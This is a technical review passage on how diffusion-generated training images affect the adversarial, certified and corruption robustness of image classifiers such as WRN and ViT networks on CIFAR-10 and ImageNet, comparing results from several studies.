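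The gains in 2026 are much larger, and the standard deviations of at most 0.44 points can't explain them. But nearly everything changed between the two studies, including the generator, the networks and the loss. Huang and colleagues also started from DINOv3, publicly released weights already trained to extract general visual features using a very large collection of other photographs. They measured their gains after 100 epochs of further training and don't report whether longer training would shrink them, as it did in 2021.

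The starting weights made a bigger difference than the generated images. In results from Huang and colleagues, a ViT-B/16 reached 54.88% when it started from DINOv3 weights but only 48.06% when it started from random weights. The first figure comes from training with generated images, and the second very probably does too, because the paper lists them side by side. If so, the outside photographs used to train DINOv3 added 6.8 points, and a network that started from DINOv3 without generated images (51.62%) also did better than one that started from random weights with them.

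This comes closer than any CIFAR-10 result to showing the combined effect of the two sources. Generated images added 3.26 points even to a network that had already benefited from outside photographs. However, DINOv3 learned from far more photographs than the four million generated images, so the comparison doesn't use equal amounts of data. None of these ImageNet experiments adds labelled or pseudo-labelled web photographs directly to adversarial training, which is how researchers used Tiny Images for CIFAR-10.

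## Tests beyond the standard attack: provable guarantees, other perturbations and corruptions

When AutoAttack fails to change a network's answer, the image counts as robust, although a better attack might still succeed. A certificate removes that doubt. It is a proof, computed for one network and one image, that no perturbation up to a given size changes the predicted class. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose certificate covers the whole perturbation limit ε. For any network,

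$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Certified accuracy can help show whether generated images make networks more robust or only harder to attack with current methods. In the second case, accuracy under attack would rise but certified accuracy would not. This check is indirect, because the adversarially trained networks on the leaderboards are not the ones that can be usefully certified. A solver can in principle verify any network, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that complete verification is NP-complete for common networks and therefore impractical for all but small ones. They also point out that a certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, so a network that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog can have a certificate for "dog".

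### Two ways to get a certificate

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier by taking a vote. It adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. Noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so a small perturbation can shift the vote only a little. If the leading class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the answer is stable within an ℓ2 distance of

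$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32, or about 82/255. Estimating the shares takes many passes through the network, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

A network with a bounded Lipschitz constant needs a single pass, and its guarantee is not probabilistic. The Lipschitz constant L is the most by which the network can magnify a distance: if two images are a distance r apart, their lists of class scores are at most Lr apart. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on L. For an ordinary network this bound is far too large to be useful, so designers constrain the layers, for instance with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve length and have a constant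 of exactly 1. A change of length s in the scores can close the gap between two of them by at most √2·s, so the certified ℓ2 radius is

$$r=\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With L = 1, a lead of 0.2 certifies a radius of 36/255, and a lead of 0.4 certifies 72/255. Training therefore has to produce large leads as well as correct answers.

Most of these tests use smaller perturbations than the attack benchmarks. The usual limit for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ2 length of 36/255, less than a third of the 128/255 used in attack-based tests. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over all 3,072 values in an image, would change each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

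### Generated images with randomized smoothing

Sehwag and colleagues added ten million DDPM images to the training data of a smoothed classifier. Their loss resembles TRADES, but the second term compares the predictions for an image and a copy with random noise added, so training involves no attack. They certified the network at an ℓ2 radius of 110/255, which contains every ℓ∞ perturbation of 2/255.

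| Training data | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 77.9% | 58.6% |
| CIFAR-10 and 500,000 photographs | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10 and 10 million DDPM images, ResNet-18 | 79.4% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10 and 10 million DDPM images, WRN-28-10 | 80.4% | 66.2% |

The certified gain of 7.6 points is almost the same as the 7.5 points that DDPM images added under AutoAttack in the same paper, for a WRN-34-10 and ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. Sehwag and colleagues don't separately explain the certified gain. Their transfer bound concerns the actual distance to the nearest error, so it applies to both kinds of test.

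The generated images also gave better results than the photographs, but there were twenty times as many generated images. The comparison with CIFAR-10 alone is also flawed, because the first two rows are Carmon and colleagues' earlier results, while each batch in the new runs combined real and generated images in equal numbers, which doubled the training time. Still, a gain of this size without any attack during training means that generated data does more than correct a weakness specific to adversarial training.

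### Generated images with Lipschitz networks

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*. They trained four published designs, two for ℓ∞ and two for ℓ2, first without generated images and then with one, five or ten million of Wang and colleagues' EDM images. In the runs with generated images, these made up 70% of the training data, but every epoch still contained 50,000 images, so both sides of each comparison trained on the same number. This is rarely true of the attack-based benchmarks.

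Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, built a larger ℓ2 network by adding eight wide, fully connected layers to an existing design. They also generated their images with EDM and tried several ratios of real to generated images. The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from both studies. Each row for Altstidl and colleagues compares runs of equal length.

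| Network | Norm and limit | Without generated images | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.00% | 37.53% | 3.53 |
| SortNet with dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.72% | 41.32% | 1.60 |
| SortNet without dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 36.50% | 41.78% | 5.28 |
| LOT, largest version | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.39% | 69.05% | 4.66 |
| GloroNet, largest version | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% | 2.91 |
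| Hu and colleagues' network | ℓ2, 36/255 | 69.2% | 78.1% | 8.9 |

Altstidl and colleagues' headline gain of 5.28 points overstates how much generated images help SortNet. It was measured without dropout, a standard protection against overfitting that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and removing dropout weakened the baseline. The best SortNet with generated images beats the best one without them by 2.06 points. On CIFAR-100, SortNet's certified accuracy rose from 9.20% to 17.28%, but again without dropout, so part of that gain may also come from a weakened baseline. The other three designs gained between 1.11 and 3.64 points on CIFAR-100.

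Certified accuracy can rise because more answers are correct or because certified radii are larger. LOT's gain came almost entirely from more correct answers. Its clean accuracy rose from 76.62% to 81.42%, while the share of correct answers with a large enough certified radius rose only from 84% to 85%. For SortNet without dropout, clean accuracy stayed at about 55%, and that share rose from 67% to 76%.

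The number of generated images made little difference. The largest LOT network reached 68.93% with one million, 69.05% with five million and 69.03% with ten million. Brau and colleagues say certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated samples, and they cite Prach and Lampert's 2025 finding that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% on CIFAR-10. These results show neither pattern, although ten million images is more than three doublings of one million. Longer training helped much more, but only with generated data. Training for 600 epochs instead of 200 raised the large LOT network from 67.47% to 69.05% with five million generated images and left it at about 64.5% without them.

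Hu and colleagues' larger gain depended on the mix of real and generated images. Certified accuracy was 75.4% with generated images alone, 76.5% with equal numbers of each, and 78.1% with three generated images for every real one. On CIFAR-100, the best mix raised certified accuracy from 39.0% to 50.1%. Replacing an older diffusion model with EDM added only about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10.

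Their procedure did use some outside data, because it discarded the 20% of generated images whose labels were least plausible according to a classifier trained on 940 million other images. This filter accounts for only a small part of the gain. With equal numbers of real and generated images, it added 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. It helps more on CIFAR-100 because, with 100 classes, the generator more often produces images that don't match their labels.

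### Why the certified gain is sometimes smaller

A WRN-70-16 trained with a million EDM images gained 8.4 points under AutoAttack for ℓ∞ and 6.7 points for ℓ2, though part of each gain came from a better training procedure. Altstidl and colleagues report smaller gains under both norms. Hu and colleagues' gain of 8.9 points is similar in size to the AutoAttack gains, but it was measured at a much smaller perturbation limit.

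Altstidl and colleagues found that networks that overfit more gain more from generated data. They measured overfitting by the generalization gap, the difference between clean accuracy on the training and test images, for each network trained without generated data. SortNet with dropout had a gap of 4.16 points and gained 1.60. Without dropout, its gap was 12.89 points, and it gained 4.27 after the same number of epochs. Robust overfitting was also almost absent, with the last epoch on average less than half a point below the best one. This would explain why certified networks often gain less than adversarially trained ones, which overfit badly on 50,000 images and leave more for extra data to correct.

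Hu and colleagues give nearly the opposite explanation. They argue that Lipschitz networks underfit because the constraint on every layer limits what they can represent. They also argue that these networks waste capacity on photographs that are atypical or close to the boundary between classes. Generated images are easier to classify on average, so adding them lets the network use more of its capacity to learn a robust boundary for typical images. As evidence, they report that training accuracy rises faster on generated data.

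That observation doesn't establish the cause. Their best evidence for a shortage of capacity is that extra layers improved certified accuracy, but those runs already included generated images. In Altstidl and colleagues' runs without generated images, removing dropout from SortNet lowered certified accuracy, which is a sign of overfitting. *LipNeXt* (2026) similarly describes very large Lipschitz networks whose clean accuracy kept improving as they grew while their certified accuracy fell. The proposed remedy was to add Hu and colleagues' generated images. Removing the hardest photographs from CIFAR-10 without replacing them would test the underfitting explanation directly. If the explanation is right, certified accuracy should rise.

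Both explanations could hold for different networks, and the training loss affects which problem a network has. Altstidl and colleagues noticed that many test images had certificates far larger than the limit required, which suggests that some of the training effort was wasted. In 2025, Lai, Huang and colleagues addressed this with a loss that stops rewarding increases in an image's lead once the lead is comfortable. Brau and colleagues list the resulting network among those that benefited from generated images.

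A certificate also depends on correct software. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues formally checked the reference code for GloRo, a method used in both GloroNet and Hu and colleagues' network, and found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius within which an attack found adversarial examples for an even larger share. More generally, a common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. This doesn't show that the CIFAR-10 results are wrong, and such an error would probably affect runs with and without generated data alike.

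Certified accuracy is far below accuracy under attack. At ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, the best network in Altstidl and colleagues' study has 41.78% certified accuracy, while Wang and colleagues' best network has 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 2/255, Sehwag and colleagues' smoothed network has 66.2% certified accuracy, while a WRN-28-10 adversarially trained with 20 million EDM images has 88.38% accuracy under attack. These are different networks, so the gap is mostly accuracy lost by making a network certifiable and doesn't measure how much AutoAttack overestimates robustness.

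### Perturbations of an untrained norm

Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of perturbation, but an attacker can use another. Huang and colleagues report how several CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 perform against ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.5.

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 8/255 (trained) | ℓ2, 0.5 (not trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
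| WRN-34-10 | None | 84.62% | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% | 72.00% |

Robustness under the untrained norm improves by 4.4 points with a million generated images and by 8.0 with 20 million, about half to two thirds as much as under the trained norm. These differences don't measure the effect of the images alone, because the network without generated images is a different, slightly larger one and trained for only 200 epochs, compared with 400 and 2,400 for the other two.

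Much of the gain that transfers to the ℓ2 attack comes from higher clean accuracy. Of the test images the model classifies correctly, 73.6% stay correctly classified under this attack without generated training images, 73.2% with a million and 76.0% with 20 million. The first million therefore increase the number of correct answers without making them more stable. Under attacks in the norm used for training, the share rises from 65% to 70% with a million generated images and to 73% with 20 million.

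A better ℓ∞ score does not guarantee a better ℓ2 score. Under ℓ∞, the WRN-70-16 scores 3.4 points higher than the WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million images, but under ℓ2 it scores half a point lower. Training against the norm used in the test matters more than any amount of generated data in this table, since a WRN-70-16 trained against ℓ2 perturbations reached 74.50% without generated images.

### When generated images lower robustness

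On ImageNet, generated images made one network easier to attack. Huang and colleagues also tested two of their ImageNet networks against ℓ2 perturbations of length 2.0.

| Network | Generated images | ℓ∞, 4/255 (trained) | ℓ2, 2.0 (not trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 54.88% | 50.75% |

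The transformer lost 2.5 points under ℓ2 while gaining 3.3 under ℓ∞. The loss is larger than the reported variation of about one point, although that variation is unusually large. The loss can't be a general effect of the generated images, because the ConvNeXt gained under both norms.

The two norms allow different attacks at this resolution. A 224×224 image has 150,528 values, and an ℓ2 attack of length 2.0 could change 1% of them by about 13/255 each. Training at ℓ∞ never changes any value by more than 4/255. More training data for the ℓ∞ task may have made the transformer better at resisting small changes everywhere and worse at resisting large local ones, but the experiment doesn't test this. With Huang and colleagues' feature alignment added, the drop in ℓ2 accuracy disappeared, and the transformer scored 55.41% without generated images and 55.81% with them.

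Sehwag and colleagues saw a slight drop with StyleGAN images on CIFAR-10, but that case is different because the drop occurred under the norm used in training and may have come from a badly tuned mixing factor. Altstidl and colleagues used a strong generator and tested each network under the norm it was built for, and they found that generated images raised certified accuracy in every configuration.

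### Blur, noise and other corruptions

Common corruptions such as blur and sensor noise can be much larger than 8/255, though they aren't chosen to fool a network. Researchers measure robustness to them on altered copies of the test sets, such as CIFAR-10-C, and average the accuracy over the types of corruption. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) used these tests to study generated images in ordinary training. It used no attacks in training or evaluation, so its results don't measure robustness to worst-case perturbations.

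They trained a WRN-28-4 with and without a million EDM images from Wang and colleagues. For each setting, they report the best of three runs.

| Dataset | Clean, without | Clean, with | Corrupted, without | Corrupted, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.61% | 95.81% | 71.55% | 72.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.43% | 80.26% | 48.11% | 51.09% |
| TinyImageNet | 61.95% | 73.37% | 24.67% | 33.43% |

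On CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.2 points, as did clean accuracy. On a second set of less familiar corruptions, accuracy rose more, from 70.5% to 74.83%, so the generated images gave some protection beyond the gain in clean accuracy. The large improvement on TinyImageNet again depended partly on photographs from outside the dataset, because the generator had trained on ImageNet.

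Simple augmentation was far more effective. TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen alteration such as a rotation or a colour change to each image, raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images to 87.1% without generated data. Siedel and colleagues' full method combines it with generated images and with style transfer, which redraws an image with the textures of a painting. The full method reached 91.35%, but the generated images contributed little to the improvement. On CIFAR-100, adding them to the other two techniques raised accuracy on corrupted images from 70.1% to 71.56%, half the gain they produced when used alone.

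On CIFAR-100, accuracy on corrupted images peaked when style transfer gave half of the generated images painted textures, even though this made the images much less realistic, raising the FID from 3.32 to 13.06. Siedel and colleagues suggest that random textures stop the network from learning the slightly wrong textures of generated images, so that it relies on their accurate shapes instead. Gaussian samples can't help in this way because they have no recognisable shapes.

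Siedel and colleagues note that all the top networks in RobustBench's adversarial rankings used generated data, while the top networks for corruptions used only rule-based augmentation. Rules can imitate many corruptions directly, for example by adding noise or changing the contrast, but not a worst-case perturbation, which depends on the network's weights.

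## Measurements: what generated data changes in the trained network

Generated images raise robust accuracy on most benchmarks, but we can't tell from the scores alone what has changed in the network. The clearest change is that, with enough generated images, robust test accuracy no longer falls late in training.

### Overfitting as the number of images grows

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with zero to 50 million EDM images. Every run lasted 400 epochs of 50,000 images. In runs that used generated images, these filled 70% of each batch. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the epoch that did best on a validation set and at the end of training. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the average number of times each training image had been used by the best epoch.

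| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch | Times seen by best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91 | 54.37% | 45.29% | 91 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 91 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 73 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76% | 62.77% | 36 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35% | 63.50% | 19 |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05% | 64.05% | 4 |
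| 50 million | 395 | 64.53% | 64.51% | Under 1 |

Without generated images, robust accuracy peaks less than a quarter of the way through training and then drops by nine points, while the training loss approaches zero. Adding 500,000 generated images eliminates the drop. Larger sets raise robust accuracy by up to another 1.8 points, but a run of this length draws only 14 million generated images in total, so most of a 50-million-image set goes unused.

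The last column suggests that repeated exposure to the same images sets off the decline. In the three runs that overfit most, robust accuracy peaked after the network had seen the average image 86 to 91 times. The run with 200,000 generated images ended at 80 repetitions, and runs with larger sets ended at far fewer. The learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to determine the timing. In two other runs without generated images, doubling the length from 400 to 800 epochs moved the peak only from epoch 86 to 88.

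A limit on repetitions would make sense if overfitting comes from memorising individual images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which networks trained with TRADES memorised adversarial examples with completely random labels. In the same experiments, memorising hard training examples lowered the training loss but raised the test error.

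However, generated images must do more than reduce how often each photograph appears in training. Without them, robust accuracy peaked when each photograph had appeared 91 times. With a million of them, each photograph appears about 120 times by the end of the run, yet robust accuracy doesn't fall. Perhaps the network can't easily memorise the photographs while most of each batch keeps changing.

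### Whether the gain is only the end of overfitting

A million generated images add 18.2 points of robust accuracy at the last epoch, but only 9.0 points if each network stops at its best epoch. Early stopping therefore closes about half of the 18.2-point gap without any generated images.

The other half may still be partly due to overfitting, because early stopping also cuts learning short. The network trained without generated images stopped at epoch 91, when the learning rate was still close to its peak, while the network trained with them saw more than four times as many batches. Longer training helps when the network doesn't overfit. With 20 million generated images, extending the run from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, extending it from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best result from 54.57% to 53.13%.

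CutMix with weight averaging allows a better comparison because it prevents robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 without a generator or early stopping. Rebuffi and colleagues trained networks with and without a million DDPM images, using either CutMix or ordinary flips and crops. The table shows how many points of robust accuracy the DDPM images added in each case.

| Dataset and norm | Network | Gain with flips and crops | Gain with CutMix |
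|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 6.29 | 3.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 6.44 | 4.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | 4.81 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 3.81 | 3.72 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 2.48 | 2.35 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 3.31 | 2.04 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 4.07 | 3.77 |

At least half of the gain remains in every row. The SVHN result is weaker evidence, since CutMix wasn't designed for digits and helped little there. The runs with DDPM images were also longer, which probably inflates both columns. Even so, generated images clearly do more than prevent overfitting.

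Wang and colleagues found that augmentation did not help a network that already had a million EDM images to train on. CutMix lowered its robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%, and none of the four other augmentations they tried improved it. Generated images seem to give a medium-sized network most of the benefit of augmentation, and they also provide benefits that augmentation does not.

The small gains from BigGAN and VDVAE images point the same way, since neither set stopped robust overfitting.

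### Distance to the nearest error

A network's margin on an image is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. Huang and colleagues tested several networks at two perturbation limits, 2/255 and 8/255, which is enough to show roughly how margins are distributed. The table groups the CIFAR-10 test images by the perturbation size at which AutoAttack succeeded.

| Network | Generated images | Wrong without attack | Up to 2/255 | Between 2/255 and 8/255 | No error found up to 8/255 |
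|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 15.4% | 6.0% | 23.3% | 55.3% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 8.9% | 4.5% | 23.3% | 63.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 7.6% | 4.1% | 21.1% | 67.3% |

Adding the first million generated images hardly changes the share of images with intermediate margins. The network makes fewer errors on unperturbed images, and more images have margins above 8/255. This looks like a general shift towards larger margins, not an improvement confined to images near the test limit. The networks compared also differ in size and training length, so the generated images may not account for the whole shift.

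Plots of the loss around individual images have been less informative. Rebuffi and colleagues drew them for the first two CIFAR-10 test images, using networks trained with CutMix, with DDPM images and with both. All the surfaces were smooth, which is some evidence that the networks' robustness isn't merely the result of gradients that the attacker can't use. Rebuffi and colleagues found the plots hard to interpret further, and two images are too few to compare training methods.

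### How many dimensions the classifier uses

Huang and colleagues also looked at the features a network computes just before its final layer. In a WRN-28-10, these are 640 numbers per image. They applied principal component analysis to these features, kept only the first K directions and passed the result to the final layer. The classification dimension is the smallest K that preserves 99% of the network's original clean accuracy.

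A second measure, the robust dimension, is the K that gives the highest accuracy on attacked images. This accuracy first rises as K grows and then falls, so attacks seem to disproportionately use directions that matter little for unperturbed images. The next table gives both measures for CIFAR-10 networks. "Alignment" is an extra training signal from the diffusion model's internal features.

| Training | Classification dimension | Robust dimension |
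|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 14 | 9 |
| No generated images, with alignment | 42 | 22 |
| Generated images | 11 | 11 |
| Generated images, with alignment | 15 | 23 |

The fall in classification dimension from 14 to 11 is small, and it means only that the directions in which the features vary most are closer to the ones the classifier needs. The final layer computes ten scores, and the predicted class depends only on the nine independent differences between them, so nine well-chosen directions are always enough to reproduce every prediction. The measured dimension can be higher because principal component analysis chooses directions by how much the features vary, not by how useful they are to the classifier.

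A lower classification dimension can't be the reason for greater robustness in general, because alignment also makes networks more robust but raises the dimension, from 14 to 42 without generated images and from 11 to 15 with them. Each figure comes from a single network, so the difference between 14 and 11 could partly reflect chance.

### Reconstructing the features from a few parts

Networks may represent more features than they have dimensions by storing them along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Some researchers suspect that adversarial examples exploit the interference between these directions. Nobody can count a real network's features directly, so Huang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure.

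A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d_j and approximates each feature vector h by combining only a few of them:

$$h\approx b+\sum_{j\in A}c_j d_j,\qquad |A|\le K$$

Here b is a fixed offset, A is the set of directions chosen for this image, and c_j is the weight of direction j. The dictionary had eight times as many directions as the feature vector has values, and K was 8, 16 or 32. A low reconstruction error means the features separate easily into a few parts.

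On ImageNet, transformers trained with generated images had a lower reconstruction error than those trained without them, and adding alignment lowered it further. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, where Huang and colleagues also measured how different the chosen directions were from each other. Alignment made the directions more distinct, but generated images had no comparable effect, so the two methods change the features in different ways.

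Reconstruction error, like classification dimension, only correlates with robustness in these experiments. Huang and colleagues didn't alter either property directly to see whether robustness would change. Earlier work found that adversarial training lowers the reconstruction error, and lowers it more when the perturbations are larger. A low error may therefore be a common trait of robust networks, regardless of how they became robust.

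Comparing networks with equal robust accuracy would help separate these possibilities. Rebuffi and colleagues report a nearly matched pair, a WRN-70-16 trained with CutMix alone and a WRN-28-10 trained with DDPM images, whose robust accuracies differ by less than a point. If the network trained with generated images had a much lower reconstruction error, robustness alone would not explain the difference, though network size might.

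### What the samples leave unused

A diffusion model computes features of its own while it removes noise. To test whether these contain anything useful that the generated images don't pass on, Huang and colleagues added a term to the adversarial training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{AT}}-\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\big(g(h_{\text{classifier}}(x+\delta)),\,h_{\text{diffusion}}(x_t)\big)$$

The classifier receives the attacked image x + δ, while the frozen diffusion model receives x_t, the original image with a little random noise added. A small trainable network g translates between the two sets of features, and sim is their cosine similarity, which is highest when they point in the same direction. The constant λ was 1.2. The classifier learns to produce features from the attacked image that predict the diffusion model's features for the original image. After training, classification requires only the classifier.

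The table shows results for a WRN-28-10 trained with a million EDM images. All rows use 400 epochs except the second.

| Source of the target features | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.12% | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| None, 800 epochs | 91.43% | 63.96% | 66.72% |
| EDM, the model that generated the images | 92.32% | 64.09% | 69.19% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91.59% | 63.60% | 68.73% |
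| Classifier trained on noisy images | – | 62.62% | – |

Aligning the classifier with EDM's features added 0.74 percentage points of accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, well above the variation between runs. The gain is modest, since doubling the training time without alignment added almost as much, but alignment takes far less extra computation. The diffusion model's features can therefore improve a classifier beyond what a million of its samples provide. With 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, alignment still added 0.55 points.

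The features give the classifier a more detailed training signal for each image than a class label does, so it can learn from them what it would otherwise have to infer from many more samples. The features needn't contain facts about the world that the samples lack. Both come from a model fitted to the same 50,000 photographs, and an unlimited supply of samples would reveal the model's whole distribution.

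Huang and colleagues used the noisy-image classifier to test whether aligning with any detailed signal would help. They gave it the same architecture as EDM's encoder and trained it on equally noisy images, but to predict classes rather than remove the noise. It was about as accurate as a simple classifier built on EDM's features, but aligning with the noisy-image classifier's features gave 62.62%, which is worse than no alignment. The benefit therefore doesn't come from EDM's architecture or from exposure to noise alone, and they conclude that the generative training objective is critical.

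That conclusion is plausible but rests on few comparisons. A classifier's features may retain little beyond the class, which the labels already supply. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues also tried DINOv3, CLIP and MAE (a model that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images) as targets. Training collapsed within a few epochs each time, even with λ reduced to 0.1. The collapse with MAE suggests that learning to reconstruct images isn't enough without learning to remove noise, but a collapsed run doesn't measure how useful the features are.

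Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast collection of web images, but its features helped less than those of EDM, which was trained only on CIFAR-10. A good match to the dataset apparently mattered more here than a larger number of training images.

The diffusion features are not very robust. An earlier defence classified images from frozen diffusion features and reported 46.0% robust accuracy, but an attack that accounts for the defence's random noise reduced this to 17.3%. Alignment seems to help mainly with recognition. Of the test images that the network classifies correctly when not attacked, 69.5% are still classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attack without alignment and 69.4% with it. With 20 million images, the share is 72.8% in both cases. Generated images, by contrast, raised both this share and clean accuracy. Alignment may still improve stability somewhat even though the share is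 constant, because the newly correct images are probably difficult ones that an attacker can easily change.

### Whether easier examples explain the gain

Huang and colleagues suggest that generated images may lower the classification dimension because they are easier to classify than photographs. Hu and colleagues had already used this idea to explain why generated images improve certified networks, which they think waste capacity on hard photographs.

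The argument could also apply to ordinary adversarial training, where a network can memorise hard photographs but gains little from it. It would also help explain why generated data is less reliable in training without attacks. Hu and colleagues cite an ImageNet study in which adding too many generated images lowered clean accuracy. In their view, networks trained without attacks can fit hard examples and learn something general from them, so diluting those examples does harm.

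Wang and colleagues' runs with different numbers of generated images give some indication of how much the images' ease matters on its own. Generated images filled 70% of each batch whether there were 50,000 or a million of them, so the average difficulty of a batch was the same if the smaller sets were random samples of the larger one. Yet at the best epoch, 50,000 generated images added 1.3 points and a million added 9.0. Most of the gain must therefore depend on having many different images.

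Each new image could still be more useful if it is easier to classify, especially for a network that would otherwise struggle to fit the data. To test this, one could rank a large pool of EDM images by their loss under a fixed robust classifier and draw two sets of a million, one as difficult as the CIFAR-10 photographs and one easier. Both sets would need to cover each class similarly well, because the easiest images may also be the least varied.
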